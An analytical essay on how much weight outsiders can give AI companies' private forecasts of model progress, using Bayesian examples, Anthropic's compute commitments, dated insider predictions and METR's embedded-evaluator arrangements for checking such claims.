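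An investment is reasonable if its expected return was good given what people knew at the time. The run in the first example is a good investment because it has a 60% chance of earning $5 billion, even though it could fail. If the chance were only 15%, it would be a bad investment even if it happened to succeed and its backers claimed to have predicted the success.

GPT-3 was a reasonable bet, largely because it cost little compared with the money OpenAI had, and it succeeded. GPT-4.5 may have been a reasonable bet that failed. If OpenAI committed to it before knowing how well small reasoning models would work, the results of the previous jump in scale were a good reason to try another.

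Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI is harder to classify. It turned out very well, but scaling curves that appeared later can't justify the original decision. Microsoft could afford to lose $1 billion and stood to gain early access to an important technology if OpenAI was right. That is a respectable argument for a speculative investment even without scaling laws.

Anthropic's valuation rose from $4.1 billion in 2023 to about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, counting all the shares it may have to issue. Early investors have made very large gains, even after new shares diluted their stakes. But they profit when someone else pays more for their shares, which can happen years before revenue from the models covers their cost. Their gains therefore don't show that the business has recovered what it spent.

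Anthropic's $895 billion in compute commitments are too recent to judge by results, but the assumptions behind them can be tested against current revenue. If half the total falls due by the end of 2030, Anthropic will owe an average of about $105 billion a year until then. To keep compute at half of revenue, it would need to take in an average of about $210 billion a year, around three times its annualized revenue in the third quarter. Revenue growth of a little over 50% a year would be enough, and Anthropic grew by nearly that much in the third quarter alone.

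Anthropic's finances look tighter over the next year than over the decade. It must pay $69.8 billion within 12 months, slightly more than it would take in if revenue stayed at the third-quarter level. To keep compute at half of revenue, revenue would have to grow about 30% every quarter. The company has $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, plus what it has just raised, so it could survive a bad year. Several bad years might ruin it, because it would have to keep making payments even if customers left.

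On these numbers, Anthropic's spending commitments look defensible as a bet on demand, but much harder to defend as a bet on scaling laws alone. Its models could match every forecast of their loss until 2030, and the company could still be unable to pay for its computers.

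## Are insiders' private forecasts good evidence for outsiders?

Anthropic forecasts how its future models will perform. METR's researchers saw the forecasts for one such model while investigating inside the company, according to the report that Mowshowitz quotes. The public has not seen them. Outsiders usually get something much vaguer. In October 2026, according to Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a conversation with an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months. When Patel asked whether the reason was a new model or an evaluation, the employee said he couldn't talk about it.

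The employee may have had excellent reasons. Everyone else has to decide how far to change their own beliefs after hearing only the conclusion.

### What an announcement is worth

Bayes' rule gives the answer once someone has estimated how likely the statement would be in each case:

new odds = old odds × P(statement if the claim is true) / P(statement if it is false)

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's private results are good, which is odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that its chief executive would announce good prospects 90% of the time if the results were good and 70% of the time if they were bad, because investors and recruits are listening either way. Dividing 0.9 by 0.7 gives the likelihood ratio, about 1.29. The announcement therefore raises the odds to 1.29 to 1, or a probability of only about 56%.

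If the company instead publishes a forecast of a model's loss before training it, the forecast might come true 90% of the time if the scaling law holds and 10% of the time otherwise. A success is then nine times as likely if the law holds, so it raises a 50% belief in the law to 90%. It would take about nine independent announcements to move a belief that far, and announcements by executives who share an employer, a set of results and a share price are not independent.

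An insider's reluctance to speak can be more informative than optimism. In the example, the executive stays quiet 10% of the time when results are good and 30% of the time when they are bad, so silence lowers the outsider's estimate of the chance of good results from 50% to 25%. In June 2024 Anthropic said it would update Opus, its largest model, later that year, and in November Amodei declined to give a date, according to TIME. His reluctance was probably better evidence about Opus than the company's assurance that month that scaling laws were holding, though there could be many reasons for it.

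These percentages are invented. The 70% matters most, because if executives almost never promised good results without having them, their promises would be as strong evidence as a successful forecast. Much of the dispute over insiders is about how often they would say the same thing if it were false.

### Why insiders might know better

Insiders can see whether a new model reached its predicted loss, and they can test it before anyone else. Some of them were right about scaling when most experts weren't. They also have a lot to lose if their models stop improving. Amodei said in November 2024 that if Anthropic couldn't produce more powerful models, "we've failed deeply as a company".

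METR's report of November 2026 is good evidence for trusting insiders' forecasts. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This surprised many people, including METR's own team, but Mowshowitz was surprised only by their reaction. Ryan Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. On this question, believing the insiders would have led to a more accurate forecast than trusting well-informed outsiders.

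METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. A company that wants to impress investors has a reason to exaggerate its progress, but a published safety policy may give it a reason to understate that progress. Outsiders therefore can't correct for bias just by subtracting a fixed amount for hype.

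### The case against deference

Narayanan and colleagues argued in December 2024 that journalists, policymakers and the AI community should stop deferring to insiders about AI's future. They cited the industry's forecasts about self-driving cars, which had been too optimistic for most of a decade. They also suggested systematically studying every prediction that prominent insiders had made in the previous ten years, which would be far better evidence than a few remembered cases.

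They accepted that insiders have private information but thought it was worth little. Many companies were close to the frontier and some published their models, so insiders could be a few months ahead at most, which matters little in a three-year forecast. Insiders had also long hinted that the public would worry more if it knew what they knew. When whistleblowers came forward, they revealed new facts about safety procedures, but they were mostly speculating like everyone else about the safety of the models themselves.

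Narayanan and colleagues also didn't think that technical expertise helped much, because universities have plenty of it and extending a trend line requires little. Business and social factors matter at least as much to what happens next, and engineers tend to neglect them. Insiders' advantages are therefore small, and they have an obvious commercial interest in what people believe. The main example was Sutskever, who changed his mind about scaling after moving to a company with less money.

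### How that case has aged

The estimate of insiders' lead, measured in months, was about right. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. So when METR published its findings on 5 November, some insiders had known about the oldest model for three or four months.

But a short lead can matter a great deal if it reveals a change of pace. The scores of the unreleased models pointed to a doubled pace at Anthropic rather than a single jump. If that pace lasted three years, it would add an extra three years' worth of progress at the old rate, so the information was important for a three-year forecast. Nobody, including insiders, knows whether the pace will last.

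The claim that many companies were near the frontier has also weakened. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts only five that had been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model costs. It judges that three of them had little to show for the money, which left OpenAI and Anthropic in the lead. With fewer companies near the frontier, a competitor's release is less likely to reveal a secret.

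Outsiders could still learn a lot from public data. In March 2026 the forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year. It said it was unclear whether the trend would last, and predicted that 2026 would provide substantial evidence.

The critics' own forecast about reasoning models is another test of how well outsiders can predict progress, and it was accurate in the short run. They expected rapid but uneven progress, with the largest gains on problems that have clear answers, such as mathematics and programming. Reasoning models were then poor agents. On a test of reproducing published research, the best agent using OpenAI's o1-mini scored 24%, while one using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, scored 38%. Narayanan and colleagues thought the causes looked fairly easy to fix, and that fixing them might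 let agents build complex, working apps from a prompt. Within two years, coding agents had become one of Anthropic's main products.

They were more doubtful about the longer run, and seem to have been too cautious. They found the evidence for scaling laws in thinking time unconvincing, and asked whether generating millions of tokens would ever help with a real problem. They also compared the excitement about reinforcement learning with that of a decade earlier, when it produced systems that mastered games but little else. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in a paper that The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* dates to the 8th. The AI had worked on it for 88 hours. The critics had expected longer thinking to work best in mathematics, so they were right about the direction, but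 they did not foresee how far it would go and, judging by public statements, few insiders did either.

### Insider forecasts with dates

Anthropic has made the most specific forecast of any leading developer. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Redwood Research, November 2025) tries to restate this forecast so that it can be proved wrong.

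Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI was hard to interpret because its wording kept changing. In its blog, Anthropic said "we expect" such systems, but its formal submission said they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which is much weaker. The essay by Amodei that the blog cited said only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. Greenblatt interpreted the forecast as a probability of about 50%, and proposed to call it wrong if AI was clearly unable to automate AI research, most remote scientific work or most remote office jobs by the start of July 2027. He himself gave the forecast a 6% chance of coming true.

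Even when the date arrives, the result may be weaker evidence about the forecasters than people expect. Suppose a reader thinks Anthropic's 50% and Greenblatt's 6% are equally likely to be the right probability. If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, the likelihood ratio is 0.94/0.50, and the reader's belief in Greenblatt's figure rises only from 50% to 65%, or to 56% if Anthropic meant 25%. If powerful AI does arrive, belief in Anthropic's 50% rises to 89%. Forecasters who don't state a clear probability can say after a miss that they meant a lower one, and still claim full credit for a hit.

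Greenblatt also worked out what would have to happen in 2026 for Anthropic to be right. AI would make Anthropic's research engineers almost three times as fast by June and five times as fast by September, and would do virtually all of their work by December. His own median forecast for December was a speed-up of 1.75 times, with AI usually completing tasks that take a person nearly a day.

Events so far fall between the two. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the recent doubling of pace to AI. Greenblatt later estimated that a fourfold gain in productivity speeds up progress by 1.75 times. Combined with METR's figure, this implies that staff were working at least four times as fast, well above what he had expected. But METR was told that AI still mainly assists people, which is far from doing virtually all the engineering.

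The definition of powerful AI gives equally mixed results. It includes the ability to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, but that AI remained "remarkably bad" at writing.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei) | March 2025 | September 2025 | missed |
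| AI "may" write essentially all code (Amodei) | March 2025 | March 2026 | missed, though hedged |
| Powerful AI (Anthropic) | March 2025 | early 2027 | open |
| AI beats humans at AI research (Anthropic employee) | October 2026 | about July 2027 | open |
| 1,000 times more training compute (Anthropic) | March 2023 | March 2028 | roughly on course |
| Automated AI research (OpenAI) | late 2025 | March 2028 | open |

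The coding forecasts are the only ones in the table whose deadlines have passed. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. In February 2026 he said that this had happened at Anthropic but not yet everywhere, and that people had read too much into his prediction. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, still calls it "clearly wrong". That seems fair, since Amodei did not limit his original prediction to one company.

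Amodei's reply is useful because the forecast described his own workplace better than the rest of the economy. An insider can be right about what the technology does for the people who build it and wrong about how quickly others will adopt it, a kind of mistake Narayanan and colleagues had warned about. The forecast also used a poor measure. According to Greenblatt, Anthropic's staff reported in 2025 that Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster, although it was probably writing more than half of their finished code.

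In the same interview, Amodei told Patel that progress had gone roughly as he expected, give or take "a year or two", which is a wide margin given that he was forecasting powerful AI within two years. OpenAI's March 2028 date is even harder to score, because chief scientist Jakub Pachocki presented it partly as an internal goal and said the company might be quite wrong about it.

These cases are too few to calculate a success rate, and both misses come from one remark by one person. People also remember the boldest forecasts, right or wrong, and forget the cautious ones.

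### Who gets remembered, and whose money it is

The argument that some insiders saw scaling early has the same problem. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, recalls in *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?* (Burry, Clark and colleagues) that in 2017 most people expected to reach general intelligence by training agents from scratch on harder and harder tasks. Research at both OpenAI and DeepMind reflected this. Only "a few people" correctly bet on more data and compute. An outsider who had deferred to the majority of insiders in 2017 would therefore have backed the wrong approach.

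If 20 groups each pursue an idea with a 10% chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. The members of a successful group will look far-sighted even if they were only lucky. The believers in scaling deserve more credit, because they kept making the same bet on larger models and it kept succeeding. But their success is evidence about them and their method, not about everyone who now works at an AI company.

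Agreement inside a company is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people choose where to work. If 10% of researchers think general AI is near, and they are ten times as likely as the others to join a leading developer, they will make up 53% of its research staff before anyone has seen a private result. Altman credited OpenAI's success partly to a "religious level of belief" in scaling, which suggests that this selection is strong.

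Insiders don't all agree. When Greenblatt wrote, he knew of nobody at Anthropic except Amodei and Clark who expected powerful AI as soon as the company officially did, though he thought many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later. An official forecast may mostly reflect the views of the company's leaders.

Insiders' spending is better evidence of their confidence than their statements are, provided they stand to lose the money. In a hypothetical example, a training run costs $1 billion and has a 30% chance of returning $2 billion, so investors lose $0.4 billion on average. An executive whose share options gain $20 million if the run succeeds, and lose nothing if it fails, gains $6 million on average. The executive would expect to gain even if success were very unlikely, so their decision to go ahead is only weak evidence of confidence. An owner's decision is much stronger evidence,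 because an owner paying for the same run would need a chance of success above 50% to expect a profit.

Real executives are somewhere in between, since their reputations and existing shares are also at risk. They also sometimes spend less than their forecasts would justify. Mowshowitz noted in February 2026 that Anthropic's investment in computing did not fully match Amodei's optimism. This caution was sensible, because a business growing about tenfold a year can ruin itself by building for growth that arrives a year late. But it means outsiders can't infer a company's forecast directly from its spending.

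### Letting someone check

A company can make a private forecast checkable without revealing how it builds its models. The simplest way is to publish the forecast in advance, as Marin does. A company that wants to keep the forecast secret can publish a cryptographic hash of it, which OpenAI could have done for GPT-4.

A third way is to give the forecast to an independent evaluator under embargo. The evaluator would record it before the training run and publish the result after the model's release. It could report how many forecasts the company had made and how large the errors were, without revealing the model's size or training compute. That would prevent the company from announcing only its successes. METR took a step in this direction when it got access to Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, but it has not said it will score them.

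An evaluator's confirmation is useful evidence only if the evaluator sometimes withholds it. If METR would confirm a company's claim 90% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, its confirmation raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 82%. There is some evidence that METR does withhold confirmation. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's staff survey was small and badly framed, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably.

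METR was just as sceptical in November. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because a gain for one person doesn't carry over to the whole company. Thomas Kwa of METR tried a less subjective measure after Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, if the code was as good as before, coding agents had at least doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

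Waiting for METR's report was reasonable, even if some people gave the companies' earlier claims too little weight. Mowshowitz complained in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people should have believed the companies months before the report. The companies were right about the acceleration, but outsiders could not tell a sound claim from an inflated one, and the same staff were also reporting a 12-fold gain.

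The check was still incomplete. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that wasn't already public. METR could only disclose what access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on them. METR acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Similarly, in a 2025 pilot, METR asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions that mattered most to a review but could not publish the answers.

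In October 2026, under an arrangement separate from that investigation, Anthropic let six METR staff into its offices on better terms. They have company laptops and nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, and the evaluators can publicly dispute those redactions. Two lower tiers of evaluator get less information, and those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish.

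These rights cover the company's risks, incidents and practices. Forecasts of model performance are not listed, and would presumably be covered only where they bear on risk. The limits also cover facts needed to check a scaling law. The evaluators can't normally see a model's architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that they may also work for other companies and that Anthropic fears leaks. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic considers compute and training information commercially sensitive. An evaluator might therefore be able to confirm that a forecast was accurate but not publish enough for others to repeat the calculation.

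OpenAI announced a similar scheme with METR and three other organisations in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Whether such schemes help with forecasts will depend on what the companies agree to include.

The reviewers' independence is also in question, because the companies choose them. METR takes no payment for this work and is funded by donations, but it accepts free use of the companies' models. Mowshowitz would have Congress subpoena the full November report, which would remove the company's control over what the government sees.

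Narayanan objected to taking insiders at their word, but he would accept evidence of this kind. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra asked him to imagine having deep access to AI companies, with internal experiments and logs showing that AI had reached the level of a team leader and was handling large sums of money. He said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. He also strongly supported such access.

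### A change of mind on public evidence

Patel heard the Anthropic employee's nine-month forecast in October, and a month later he announced that his expectations had changed, though he argued mostly from public results. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

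Progress in mathematics persuaded him. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem. These results are much better evidence than an executive's confidence, because anyone with the training can check a proof.

The inference from mathematics to AI research is less secure. Toby Ord had objected that AI was automating proofs but showed little sign of producing powerful questions or new fields. Patel answered that this matters less for AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe works and needs little new theory. It's a good reply, but checking a proof takes little compute, whereas testing a training method at full scale can take an enormous amount.

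Besides public results, Patel cited METR's report and company figures, including Anthropic's claim that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Outsiders can't verify that figure. Still, his change of mind carries some weight because it went against his published views. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says he had spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. One reader who uses AI every day in his job told Patel that his own experience was nothing like what the essay described.

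Better public evidence has not produced agreement either. On 27 November, Patel (2026) hosted the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20%. Erdil would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of four to reach even odds. An announcement like the one in the first example would move him from 20% to 24%.
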